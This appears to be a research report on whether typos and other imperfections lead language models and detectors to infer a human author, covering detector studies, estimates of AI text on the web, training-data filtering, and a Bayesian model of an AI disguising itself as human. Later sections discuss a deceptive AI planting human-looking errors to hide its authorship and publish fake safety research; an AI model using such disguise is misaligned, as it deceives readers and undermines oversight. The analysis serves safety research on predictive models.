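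The test also needs a case with an obvious answer, such as an opening where the writer mentions being a chatbot. If the scores don't change even then, finding no effect from errors would mean little. The test should include large base models as well as small ones, since Laubrock tested none above 12 billion parameters. If the author scores and the continuations disagree, the continuations matter more for safety, because the model could write what a harmful author would write even if it outputs "human" when prompted to identify the author.

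## Which imperfections does a model take as signs of a human author?

People make more typos than language models do, but no published experiment seems to have tested whether models treat a typo as a sign of a human author. Human readers pay attention to mistakes, although inexperienced readers often take them as signs of a machine. When AI models explain why they think a person wrote a text, they often point to specific detail, which an error-free text can also have.

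| Imperfection | Does it separate human from AI text? | Human readers | AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typos and grammar slips | Yes, people make more | Experienced readers see a human, inexperienced ones often an AI | No direct test |
| Typos the writer corrects | Unknown | Seem human in a live chat | No direct test |
| Hedges | Depends on which AI wrote the text | Little evidence | Strong models cite them as signs of AI |
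| Digressions | Unclear | Irrelevant detail can suggest an AI | Asides can suggest Claude |
| Personal quirks | Generic ones don't, individual ones can | Family stories and "I" seem human | Strong models can recognise individual writers |
| Uneven polish | Human texts vary more from one to the next | Variety seems human | Some models cite regular structure as a sign of AI |
| Factual mistakes | Depends on the mistake | Seldom an important cue | Precise detail seems human, perhaps even if it is wrong |

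### Typos and grammar slips

In the relationship advice described earlier, people made about six times as many spelling mistakes as language models did. The gap can be much smaller. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, studied short self-descriptions for job, dating and home-rental profiles, some taken from real websites and others written by AI models of the GPT-3 generation. Crowdworkers reported grammatical problems in 19.6% of their ratings of human profiles and 14.8% of their ratings of AI profiles, so they were only 1.3 times as likely to report one in a human profile. If AI wrote half of the profiles, such a report would raise the probability of a human author from 50% to 57%.

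Jakesch and colleagues asked 4,600 people to say which profiles were written by AI. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance. Neither paying them for correct answers nor telling them after each answer whether it was right made a real difference. But they made similar mistakes. They were 5% more likely to attribute a profile to an AI if it had grammatical problems, although such profiles were 15% less likely to be by an AI. Some participants said that errors were signs of a poor AI, and others said that they were signs of a fallible human. These opposite readings may have partly cancelled out, which would explain the small overall effect.

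For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 nonfiction articles from publications such as the New York Times and National Geographic, and had AI models write 150 more under the same titles. In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used such models for writing identified 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The inexperienced readers believed that people were more likely than AI to write grammatical sentences, while the experienced readers knew that people make more grammatical errors. Four inexperienced readers are too few to show what the public now believes, but their view matches the one Jakesch and colleagues found among thousands of people.

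The majority vote of the five experienced readers was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. Experience alone doesn't guarantee such skill. Russell and colleagues found one of the five in a pilot study, then tested ten more people with similar backgrounds, and only four did well enough to join.

These readers relied more on vocabulary and sentence structure than on mistakes. They mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of their explanations, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar or punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7%, and the sound of quotations in 22.3%. Some remarks about grammar or punctuation weren't about errors, such as one about an article's lively mix of dashes and brackets. The human articles came from professional publications that proofread their work, yet the readers never classed one as AI by majority vote, so skilled readers can evidently recognise a person's writing after an editor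 has removed the mistakes.

One of the five readers relied heavily on informality as a sign of human writing. When OpenAI's o1-pro wrote articles with contractions and slang, this reader detected only 17% of them. When Russell and colleagues also told o1-pro how to avoid the usual signs of AI writing, the same reader detected none.

Russell and colleagues then gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a guidebook based on the readers' clues and asked it to judge the same articles. With the guidebook, GPT-4o caught 76% of the AI articles, up from 71%, but it also wrongly flagged 8.7% of the human articles, up from 6.7%. With or without the guidebook, it missed nearly all of the articles that o1-pro had written to avoid detection. Giving GPT-4o the clues was therefore not enough to make it judge as experienced readers do. Because the guidebook covered many clues at once, the experiment can't show how grammatical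 errors in particular affected GPT-4o's judgments.

### Mistakes that the writer corrects

A typo can make a writer seem more human if the writer corrects it. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024) had 518 people chat with a scripted chatbot without telling them whether it was a person or a program. In one version the chatbot typed "helo" instead of "help" and "talking" instead of "taking", then corrected both mistakes. In another it left them uncorrected, and in a third it made none. People rated the chatbot's humanness, on a scale from 1 to 7, at 4.07 when it corrected its typos, 3.50 when it left them and 3.45 when it made none. Uncorrected typos made no measurable difference, even after excluding the many people in that group who failed to identify the typo afterwards.

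Bluvstein and colleagues suggest that correcting a typo shows that the writer is paying attention and cares what others think. Participants in a pilot study did not expect this effect, and predicted that customers would be less interested in dealing with a service agent who made and corrected typos.

A higher humanness rating doesn't necessarily mean that participants believed a person was writing. The score combined direct questions about whether the agent seemed human with questions about whether it would get a joke and whether it ever got tired. In another experiment, participants who knew the agent was a chatbot still rated it higher when it corrected "esle" to "else", at 3.25 instead of 2.53. The rating rose much more, from 3.14 to 4.97, among participants who hadn't been told what the agent was. Part of the effect is probably a change in belief, and part is just a warmer impression.

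Corrections are often visible in chat logs and forum posts but rarely in finished reports. A base model trains on plenty of chat logs and forum posts, so it could have learned that a line such as "*help", which corrects an earlier typo, usually comes from a person.

A narrator's self-correction can point to an AI author. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked recent models to judge who wrote a text and explain their answers. The best were about as accurate as Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI text. When Google's Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed short stories to Claude, it often mentioned that the narrator corrects a statement mid-sentence. This is a literary device, not a repaired typo, but a model trained on many such stories may no longer treat self-correction as especially human.

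### Hedges and digressions

The AI judges in the study by Desai and colleagues cited hedged assertions as a sign of AI prose. Hedging might also suggest a human expert, since careful experts hedge when their evidence is incomplete, as it often is.

This may be truer of some AI models than others. The judges described news articles and opinion pieces by OpenAI's GPT models as full of hedges and noted that the news articles admitted gaps in the evidence. They associated Google's Gemini with intensifiers and dramatic adjectives. Removing every hedge from a text could therefore make it look less like GPT without making it look more human.

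These results show what the judges mentioned, not how often hedges appear in comparable human and AI texts. They are especially weak evidence about academic papers, where human authors routinely hedge. A fair comparison would need human and AI papers reporting the same findings, since a tentative result calls for more hedging than a firm one. Yuan and colleagues also looked for eight kinds of cue, including hedging, in AI judges' explanations, but hedging was not among the four for which they reported a consistent pattern.

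Digressions aren't a reliable sign of a human author either. The experienced readers in the study by Russell and colleagues associated irrelevant details and over-explaining with AI, and Gemini 4 Argon listed parenthetical asides among Claude's habits. None of these studies counted how often people and AI systems digress, so it is unclear whether the readers or Gemini were right in general.

### Personal quirks and uneven polish

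Generic personal touches are easy to imitate. Jakesch and colleagues found that participants tended to think a person had written a profile if it was in the first person or about family life, but these features were about equally common in human and AI profiles. The researchers then used people's past judgements to select AI profiles that would seem especially human. New participants judged 65.7% of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles people had written.

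An individual's habits are much harder to confuse with an AI's, at least for a model familiar with that person's writing. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, an AI research conference, which had never published the reviews. The model named the right reviewer 55% of the time without a list of candidates or web access. On recent Reddit comments, it named the right account 31% of the time.

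Such recognition depends on how much of the writer's work a model has seen. Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, identified none of 91 stories by unfamiliar authors. Style only partly explains the recognition, because clues in the content remained after an AI paraphrased the text.

The prompt for this task stated that the author was human, so the results do not measure how strongly a quirk favours a human over an AI. They do suggest that a model could infer a human author from error-free text by recognising whose writing it is. If the text reads like the work of a particular mathematician, the model has good reason to expect the same person to have written the rest. Most people have published far too little for a model to recognise their writing.

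Unevenness is a more general human trait. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) asked 19 language researchers to tell human from AI text in nine languages, mostly by comparing pairs. They were right 87.6% of the time on average. The human texts had typos and grammatical errors, and also varied more in length, structure, style and emotion, while the AI texts tended to follow a formula. When the team prompted for more variety and concrete detail, accuracy fell to 72.5% on the 13 datasets they tested again. Variety was still one of the human traits that AI systems had difficulty imitating.

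Much of this variety is between texts, however. A person comparing a hundred student essays can notice that the AI ones have the same shape, but a predictor continuing a single report has only that report as evidence. It can still use unevenness within the report, such as widely varying sentence lengths.

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human*, Dentella, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured variety by how often 27 common words, such as "the", "that" and "not", appeared. They compared 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia entries with ChatGPT-3.5's versions on the same topics. The human essays differed clearly from the human encyclopedia entries, while ChatGPT's essays and entries were much more alike. Within each genre, however, ChatGPT's texts varied about as much as the human ones, even though the human texts had many authors. In this case, human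 variety came largely from adapting to the text's purpose, and careful editing would not remove it.

ChatGPT also used more nouns, more adjectives in front of nouns, and fewer adverbs and past-tense verbs than people did. None of these habits is a mistake, so a proofreader could correct every error in a human essay and barely change its mix of nouns and verbs. A predictor could still use that mix to identify the essay as human-written.

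These habits may have changed, since ChatGPT-3.5 is an old model. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) found that many proposed markers of AI writing work only for certain models or kinds of text, though measures of vocabulary richness were useful throughout. *Represented but misread* found that some cues reverse between news articles and chat messages.

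Regularity also appears often in AI judges' explanations. In a sample that Yuan and colleagues analysed, GPT-4o's explanations referred to structure or formatting in 91.4% of the cases where it correctly identified an AI text, but in only 33.3% of the cases where it misclassified one as human. This suggests that an AI text with a less orderly structure is more likely to pass as human, at least with GPT-4o.

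### Factual mistakes

Readers seldom have time to check facts, and Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy because it did not seem to be an important cue for their readers. Bluvstein and colleagues left open whether giving wrong information would affect people the same way a typo does.

Anyone could get a date wrong, but quoting an expert who doesn't exist is a factual mistake that points towards an AI. When Russell and colleagues asked the models for articles with quotations from experts, the models often made the experts up. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One of the five experienced readers noticed these names, and another often judged an article by whether its quotations sounded natural. In the more recent study by Desai and colleagues, AI judges listed invented sources and quotations as typical of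 news articles by Gemini.

AI judges seem to associate precision with human authors. When Desai and colleagues asked them separately who had written a text's words and who had come up with its ideas, the judges took precise factual and technical detail as a sign that the ideas were human. The same cue can mislead a weaker judge. In one case that Yuan and colleagues describe, DeepSeek-V3 took the detail and coherence of a text on medical malpractice as evidence of a human author, although GPT-3.5 had written it.

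If predictive models treat precise detail as a sign of a human author, an accurate expert report could look more human than a vague one with a few mistakes. That would weaken the concern that error-free text signals an AI author. Precise detail may not remain a reliable cue, because AI judges already describe Claude's opinion pieces as dense with accurate real-world detail.

### Do the cues explain the verdicts?

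People and models may both give reasons for a judgement that had little to do with how they made it. In *It's Giving AI*, Velasquez and Teston (2026) asked 76 readers to judge who had written research abstracts. They concluded that the judgements rested on a "felt sense" that readers struggled to put into words. One reader found it "hard to say exactly what tipped me off".

Desai and colleagues tested one of the cues that models cite, the dates in a text. In 9.5% of its explanations for fully human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was too old to be by an AI. The researchers then changed every year in 190 documents to 2026. No more than four of the model's verdicts on who wrote the words changed, about as many as when it judged the same documents twice. The same was true of its verdicts on the ideas, and of two other strong models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a weaker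 model, changed 30 of its 190 verdicts on the ideas, nearly all from human to AI.

So a strong model may cite a cue it could judge almost as well without, while a weaker model may depend on that cue. The same could be true of hedges, asides and precise detail, since the evidence for them in these studies comes mainly from the models' explanations. The judges were also post-trained, so a base model continuing a text might respond to the same cues differently.

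### Errors in the writing of English learners

In 2023, Liang and colleagues reported that several AI-text detectors often flagged essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated. Many detectors of the time measured how predictable a text's wording was to a language model, and treated predictable text as likely AI-generated. People writing in a second language often choose common words and simple sentences, which are easy to predict. Their essays also tend to contain more errors than native speakers' essays, but the detectors often flagged them anyway.

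The best current detectors seem to have largely overcome this problem. The 11,689 human texts that Desai and colleagues used include 657 essays by English learners. Pangram 4.1 classified 99.9% of the texts correctly. Even if all its mistakes were on learners' essays, it flagged fewer than 3% of those essays. The rate could be higher for new essays, since the collection is public and the detector may have been trained on some of it.

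Cheaper models are less reliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model released in July 2026, wrongly attributed the wording of 18% of the human texts to an AI. That figure covers all kinds of human writing, so it doesn't show whether learners' texts are still misattributed more often than those of native speakers.

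## Does polished writing on the web now come mostly from AI?

AI now writes about half of new English-language articles online but a smaller share of web pages overall. Estimates for English-language pages in summer 2026 range from 10% to 33%. University and government sites have far less AI text than commercial ones. The chance that an AI wrote a polished page therefore depends heavily on the page's type and age.

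### Counting AI-written pages

For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies a large part of the web about once a month. They ran 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026 through Open Pangram, a freely available AI-text detector. In July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Many of the others were older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35%.

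The 35% estimate covers only recent pages that have a publication date in their code. Only 10% to 15% of pages have one, and Pew Research Center warns that these are not a random subset of the web. News sites and blogs probably add such dates more often than shops and company websites, so the figure may be more accurate for articles than for product pages.

Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, also arrived at 35%, but for pages that first appeared around the first half of 2025. They sampled English-language pages from the Internet Archive, month by month from August 2022 to May 2025, and took the oldest saved copy of each. The Pew figure covers everything dated since late 2022 that was still online, so the match is partly a coincidence.

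The highest estimate comes from the marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026). Graphite ran three detectors on 55,400 English-language articles and listicles. The AI share of new articles reached 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Graphite suspects that it levelled off because AI articles do badly in search engines. Its estimate is probably higher than the one by Dolezal and colleagues because Graphite sampled only articles and listicles, while they accepted any page with a paragraph of at least 100 words. The difference in dates can't explain the gap, because Graphite's figure was already 49.6% in early 2025.

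### A threefold disagreement

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million Common Crawl pages in all languages. They estimate that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained AI-written or AI-edited text. Among English pages, the figure is 33%, more than three times the Pew estimate from a month earlier, although both studies relied mainly on Open Pangram.

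One difference is that Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detector's mistakes. If a detector flags a share F of pages, wrongly flags a share f of human pages and catches a share s of AI pages, the true AI share is

(F − f) / (s − f)

Pages from before ChatGPT suggest that Open Pangram wrongly flagged about 1% of human-written pages in the Pew study. In benchmark tests, it caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts. Correcting for both error rates raises the Pew estimate only from 10% to 13%. The estimate would reach 33% only if the detector caught just 28% of AI pages.

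That seems too low. Pangram's commercial detector gave Pew similar totals and missed only 1.4% of AI articles in Graphite's tests. But the articles in those tests were generated from simple prompts and may be easier to detect than AI text on real websites. The studies also prepared their pages differently. Visokay and colleagues kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, while Pew's text may have included menus and other clutter that dilutes signs of AI.

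The higher estimate has weaknesses too. Visokay and colleagues ran a second detector, Binoculars, on English pages, but by their own model's estimate it did little better than chance on real web pages. Their result therefore depends heavily on how well they estimated the errors of Open Pangram. They set Open Pangram to flag pages more readily than Pew did, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022. The true share for English pages could lie anywhere between the two estimates.

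Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles had plateaued. These findings can both be right, since the share of all pages can keep rising towards 50% while the share of new articles stays there. But with a constant flow of new articles, that rise would slow down, so the acceleration suggests that AI text is spreading to other kinds of page. About four fifths of the growth came from the sites that other sites link to least, such as those of small businesses, local organisations and individuals.

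People may see less AI-written text than its share of pages suggests. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found that AI wrote most of the prose on at least 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl in the first seven months of 2026, compared with at least 13.6% of the sites in Bing's search results in 2025.

### Human writing that AI has polished

All these counts include some text that people wrote and an AI then edited. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that a writer may use AI for an outline, a draft or a final edit, which makes it harder to classify the author as human or AI. Detectors differ in how they classify such mixed text. Visokay and colleagues report that Open Pangram flagged 94% of 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with AI, while Binoculars flagged 34%.

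Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked three AI models to revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, using comments from a human expert. The students' own revisions were small and differed from one essay to the next. The AI models made larger changes and pushed the essays in a common direction, even when the researchers asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

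In one essay, a student argued that the benefits of self-driving cars don't outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America isn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model instructed to correct only the grammar, deleted "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, so America isn't ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its premise no longer supports its conclusion.

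Error-free text is weaker evidence of an AI author when people also use AI to polish their own writing. Suppose AI wrote 10% of texts, people wrote another 10% and had an AI polish them, and people wrote the other 80% alone. If 95% of the AI-written and AI-polished texts are clean, and 31% of the rest are, then a clean text has a 22% chance of being written by an AI and an equal chance of being polished human work. Counting both as AI would give 43%. For the worry about misaligned authors, the lower figure is usually the relevant one, because a person decided what the polished text should argue, although an AI editor can change that too, as the edited essay shows.

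### What the base rate does to the inference

We assume that a clean text is three times as likely to come from an AI as from a human, roughly the ratio for short peer reviews. The table applies this ratio to the AI shares from the Pew study and from Visokay and colleagues.

| Kind of page | AI share, Bestvater and colleagues | If the page is clean | AI share, Visokay and colleagues | If the page is clean |
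| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .gov | 0.8% | 2% | 5.8% | 16% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 3% | 6.1% | 16% |
| .org | 4.6% | 13% | 14.6% | 34% |
| .com | 9.3% | 24% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% | 62% | no estimate | |

With this ratio, a clean page is more likely to be by an AI than by a person once AI writes more than 25% of pages. If AI writes 50% of new articles, as Graphite estimates, a clean new article would have a 75% chance of being by an AI. A clean page on a government site would still probably be by a person, whichever study is right.

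The lowest figures are the least certain. The 0.8% for .gov is about five pages out of 669, and the same detector flagged 0.2% to 0.4% of .gov pages before ChatGPT existed. Some or all of those five pages could be false alarms.

A ratio of 3 is also only an assumption here. Web pages vary much more than peer reviews. The real ratio could be higher for restaurant reviews, which people often write carelessly, than for corporate reports that several employees have proofread.

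### Does polish predict an AI author within one kind of page?

A predictor can usually infer what kind of page it is continuing, so clean text signals an AI author only if, for instance, a clean company blog is more likely to be by an AI than a careless one. No published study seems to have counted errors in a random sample of web pages and compared AI and human pages of the same kind.

The closest evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who generated news texts and stories with AI and found that these needed far fewer grammatical corrections than the human originals. That supports the idea that clean grammar points to an AI author within a genre. But texts generated for a study don't show how clean the AI pages on real websites are, or how often human publishers now run their own text through an AI.

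Detector studies can't easily show whether polished writing on the web now comes mostly from AI. If a detector partly relies on smooth, regular prose to recognise AI, the pages it flags will tend to be smooth whether or not an AI wrote them. Researchers would need pages whose authorship they knew from another source, such as a publisher's records.

The evidence does not show that AI pages are more accurate. Dolezal and colleagues asked 50 people to check factual claims from their sample. As the AI share of new pages rose from almost nothing to about a third, the share of false claims showed no significant trend. A large difference in accuracy between AI and human pages should have produced a trend, but comparing monthly averages could easily miss a small difference. The researchers also found no significant evidence that writing style had become more uniform.

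*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) estimates that 4.4% of the new English Wikipedia articles it examined from August 2024 contained significant AI text. These articles looked worse by some measures of quality. They had fewer references and fewer links to other Wikipedia articles than other new articles did, which suggests that an AI article can be fluent but poorly researched.

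Some habits of style that don't affect correctness have become more common along with AI text. Bestvater and colleagues compared recent pages with those from early 2023 and found that em dashes had nearly doubled, from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words, and that Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list) had risen by 63%.

Across different kinds of page, polished writing might even be a sign of a human author. Government offices, universities and large publishers probably edit their pages more carefully than the average small business, and they use less AI text. Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, which include Harvard and the Financial Times, and at 27.5% on the least linked.

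### From web pages to training data

A predictor learns its base rates from its training data, which can differ greatly from the current web. Developers usually start with crawls such as Common Crawl, extract the text, remove duplicates and filter for quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) describes a common kind of filter. A large language model scores sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, a much smaller model learns to imitate those scores, and developers keep the pages that score above a threshold. Models trained on data filtered this way include Meta's Llama 3.

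Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had an AI model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. All three filters they tested scored the new versions higher on average. The average score from FineWeb-Edu, a widely used filter, rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. Depending on the filter, 5% to 7% of pages went from a score of 2 or lower to one that passed a threshold of 3. The higher scores may reflect the encyclopedic style rather than AI writing as such, since the study had no human rewrites for comparison.

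Some filters learn more directly from AI text. One of the filters for *GneissWeb* (2025), a training dataset, learned from 200,000 examples of good documents, 190,000 of them written by an AI. *Gaperon* (2025) explains that the filter for another dataset, DCLM, learned to prefer AI-generated instructions and popular Reddit explanations to ordinary web text. In *It's All Training* (2026), the FineWeb-Edu filter gave documents from a fully AI-generated collection an average score of 2.23, compared with 1.64 for Wikipedia articles and 1.21 for general web pages.

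A filter that keeps AI pages at a higher rate than human ones raises the AI share of the data. For example, if AI wrote 24% of pages, and the filter keeps 15% of the AI pages and 10% of the human ones, the AI share rises to 32%. However, a filter that selects educational material may also favour university sites, which have little AI text. Nobody seems to have published the AI share of a large dataset before and after filtering, so even the direction of the overall effect is uncertain.

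Filtering also changes the human text. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text favoured writing from wealthy, educated, urban areas. If a filter discards careless human pages, the remaining human writing will be cleaner, and error-free text will be weaker evidence of an AI author. Suppose filtering raises the share of human texts that are clean from 31% to 60%. The likelihood ratio then falls from about 3 to 1.6. A clean text would have a 43% chance of an AI author in the filtered data, compared with 49% on the unfiltered web, even though the filter raised the AI share from 24% to 32%.

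Developers also add AI text to training data on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports training about 600 models on web text, AI-generated text or mixtures that were one third or two thirds AI-generated. The AI text consisted of rephrased web pages and textbooks. *It's All Training* describes a method that uses only AI-generated text. The leading companies mostly don't disclose how much they add. If a third of a model's training text were deliberately AI-generated, and AI had also written 24% of the rest, the total would be 49%.

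Older crawls lower the average AI share of a training dataset. The growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report imply that AI wrote about 2% of all pages until early 2023, 11% in January 2025 and 24% in August 2026. If a developer gave equal weight to every month since January 2019, the dataset's AI share would be only about 6%. A predictor trained on it could still learn that the share is higher among recent pages, and assign a higher probability to an AI author when a text mentions events from 2026.

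### Training without AI text

Hubinger and colleagues considered training a predictor only on text from the past, before AI text was common or powerful AI was likely. AI authors would be rare in that training data. If AI wrote one in 1,000 of the texts, and AI texts were three times as likely as human texts to be error-free, an error-free text would have about a 0.3% chance of being written by AI.

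Several small models of this kind exist, mostly for historical research. The largest one compared in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on English text published before 1930. The training text for the others ends at dates from 1875 to 1913. None of these models can have learned from AI-written text unless something modern slipped into the data. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that Talkie's developers transcribed scanned pages with conventional text recognition because modern AI tools can insert present-day facts into old text. Conventional recognition often misreads letters, so Talkie may have learned to expect errors that no human author made.

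Training only on old data limits what a model can do. Talkie learned from 260 billion tokens, while modern training sets contain trillions. Nothing written before 1930 can teach a model about machine learning. Hubinger and colleagues expected this approach to make predictors much less competitive, because it excludes so much data and so many useful prompts. A cutoff at the end of 2021 would limit a model less, but it would leave out recent AI safety research.

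They also considered training on all available text and then asking only about the past. The training data would include what really happened, so a prompt describing a different past would contradict it. The model might then treat the text as fiction, or as evidence that a deceptive AI had manipulated the record. *Time Machine Experiments* reports a related problem with current models, which don't reliably ignore later information when prompted to act as if they had an earlier cutoff.

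Removing AI text from the training data doesn't guarantee output that reads as human. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found that none of the models tested, including Talkie, was entirely free of a style that language models share. In Talkie's case, the cause could be post-training or the way programs choose words from a model's probabilities, rather than the original training data.

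The remaining option is to keep recent text and remove whatever a detector flags. Filtering with Open Pangram would reduce an AI share of 24% to about 8%, given the error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured on English text. A detector that missed only 1.4% of AI text would reduce the share to less than 0.5%. Either way, the remaining AI text would be the AI text that looks most human, so a predictor could learn that AI authors are rare but write much as people do.

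Hubinger and colleagues doubted that removing all AI-written text from the training data would be enough. A model trained on a lot of text about AI, but none written by AI, might learn never to predict an AI author, or it might still predict one in circumstances its training data didn't cover. A powerful AI could also persuade people to write particular things, and their text would pass any test of human authorship.

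## Would human-looking mistakes make a predictor expect a human?

Typos in otherwise flawless work make a human author more likely, but they can also make an AI posing as a human more likely, because both make typos. Typos are therefore evidence only against an AI that isn't posing as a human.

### Turing's wrong sum

The mathematician Alan Turing described this kind of disguise in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He imagined a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to work out which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could set some sums and identify the machine by its "deadly accuracy". Turing replied that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately get some of them wrong. He also noted that the reverse disguise would fail, because a man pretending to be the machine would soon give himself away by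 being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic.

One of the sample exchanges contains a mistake of this kind. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621 instead of 105721. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* argues that Turing probably planted the error for alert readers. It is a very human error, since forgetting to carry a 1 from the tens to the hundreds gives this answer.

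The machine also has to choose the right kind of mistake, and Turing expected a mechanical fault to show up as an unsuitable choice. The paper also describes a digital computer imitating an analogue machine whose answers are slightly inexact. To pass, the computer has to make each error about as often as the analogue machine does. If the interrogator asks for the value of π, it could pick at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55% chance of choosing 3.14 and only about a 5% chance of choosing each of the two extreme values.

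### Three possible authors

A text with flawless substance and a few typos could be by a human, an AI posing as a human, or an AI writing in its usual way, which produces very few typos. Some AI authors already pose as humans. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor AI models could tell AI-written fake product reviews from real ones. A deceptive AI that publishes fake safety research would also have a reason to look human. Hubinger and colleagues doubted that every such AI would try to fool readers, but thought the danger existed as long as some did and the predictor had information about them.

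The following figures show how a predictor might weigh the three authors.

| Author | Share of texts | Texts with flawless substance | Texts with typos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 90% | 0.8% | 90% |
| Open AI | 9% | 50% | 2% |
| Disguised AI | 1% | 50% | 90% |

The 0.8% matches the share of AI research papers in which the GPT-5 checker found nothing to flag. The other figures are invented. The calculation treats typos and substantive errors as independent for each kind of author.

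Out of 100,000 texts, 5,720 have flawless substance. Humans wrote 720 of them, open AIs 4,500 and disguised AIs 500. Given flawless substance alone, the probability of a human author is about 13%, of an open AI 79% and of a disguised AI 9%.

Of these 5,720 texts, 1,188 also contain typos: 648 by humans, 90 by open AIs and 450 by disguised AIs. The probabilities are now about 55% for a human, 8% for an open AI and 38% for a disguised AI. The typos reduce the total probability of an AI author from 87% to 45%, but more than quadruple the probability of a disguised one.

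Humans and disguised AIs leave typos equally often, so the typos don't help distinguish them. There are initially 90 human texts for every text by a disguised AI. The flawless substance lowers that ratio to 1.44 to 1, with or without the typos.

The 38% is not the probability of a misaligned author, since most disguised AIs may be working for someone who wants a cover letter to look personal. But a deceptive AI would also hide its authorship, and typos make it more likely that an AI author is a disguised one. Disguised AIs write 10% of all AI texts with flawless substance, but 83% of those that also contain typos.

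### When the result disappears

The rise in the probability of a disguised author depends on the assumptions. The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the probabilities for a text with flawless content, before and after the predictor takes the typos into account.

| Changed assumption | Human, before | Disguised AI, before | Human, after | Disguised AI, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
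| None | 13% | 9% | 55% | 38% |
| Disguised AIs write 0.1% of texts and open AIs 9.9% | 13% | 0.9% | 82% | 6% |
| Half of human texts have flawless substance | 90% | 1% | 99% | 1.1% |
| Disguised AIs leave convincing typos in only 10% of their texts | 13% | 9% | 82% | 6% |
| Disguised AIs get the substance right as rarely as people do | 14% | 0.2% | 87% | 1% |
| Disguised AIs and open AIs write 5% of texts each | 13% | 44% | 22% | 76% |

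On a short or easy task, where half of human texts get everything right, typos have almost no drawback. They rule out most AIs that don't hide what they are, and an AI posing as a human remains about as improbable as it was before the text was read. Typos become a problem when hardly any human could have got the substance right.

How well an AI can imitate human typos also matters. With the other figures unchanged, typos make a disguised AI more likely only if it leaves convincing ones in more than about 14% of its texts. Below that rate, typos are evidence against a disguised AI, though weaker evidence than they are against an open AI.

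If an AI made errors of substance as often as people do, this calculation could not distinguish its texts from human ones, but they would also stay rare, at one for every 90 by humans. The worrying result requires an AI that disguises only the surface of its work. An AI would have reason to do that if it needed excellent substance, for example to persuade experts that it had solved a hard problem.

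### Generated mistakes and real ones

Deliberate mistakes can give a writer away. CREST's *Forensic Authorship Analysis* describes a ransom note whose writer wanted the money left in a "trash kan" but spelled harder words correctly. This suggested that the writer was only pretending to be poorly educated, which turned out to be true. The same sentence also contained "devil strip", a phrase used mainly in Akron, Ohio, which finally narrowed down the suspects.

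Even ordinary typos follow patterns that randomly swapped letters would not. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021) found that typing errors depend strongly on which keys are close together and which letters sound alike, and that they tend to fall towards the end of a text.

Researchers have generated grammatical errors to train programs that correct grammar, but early attempts had mixed results. In *The Unbearable Weight of Generating Artificial Errors for Grammatical Error Correction* (2019), many generated errors did not look human. One changed "not much better" to "not much downward", a mistake that few learners of English would make.

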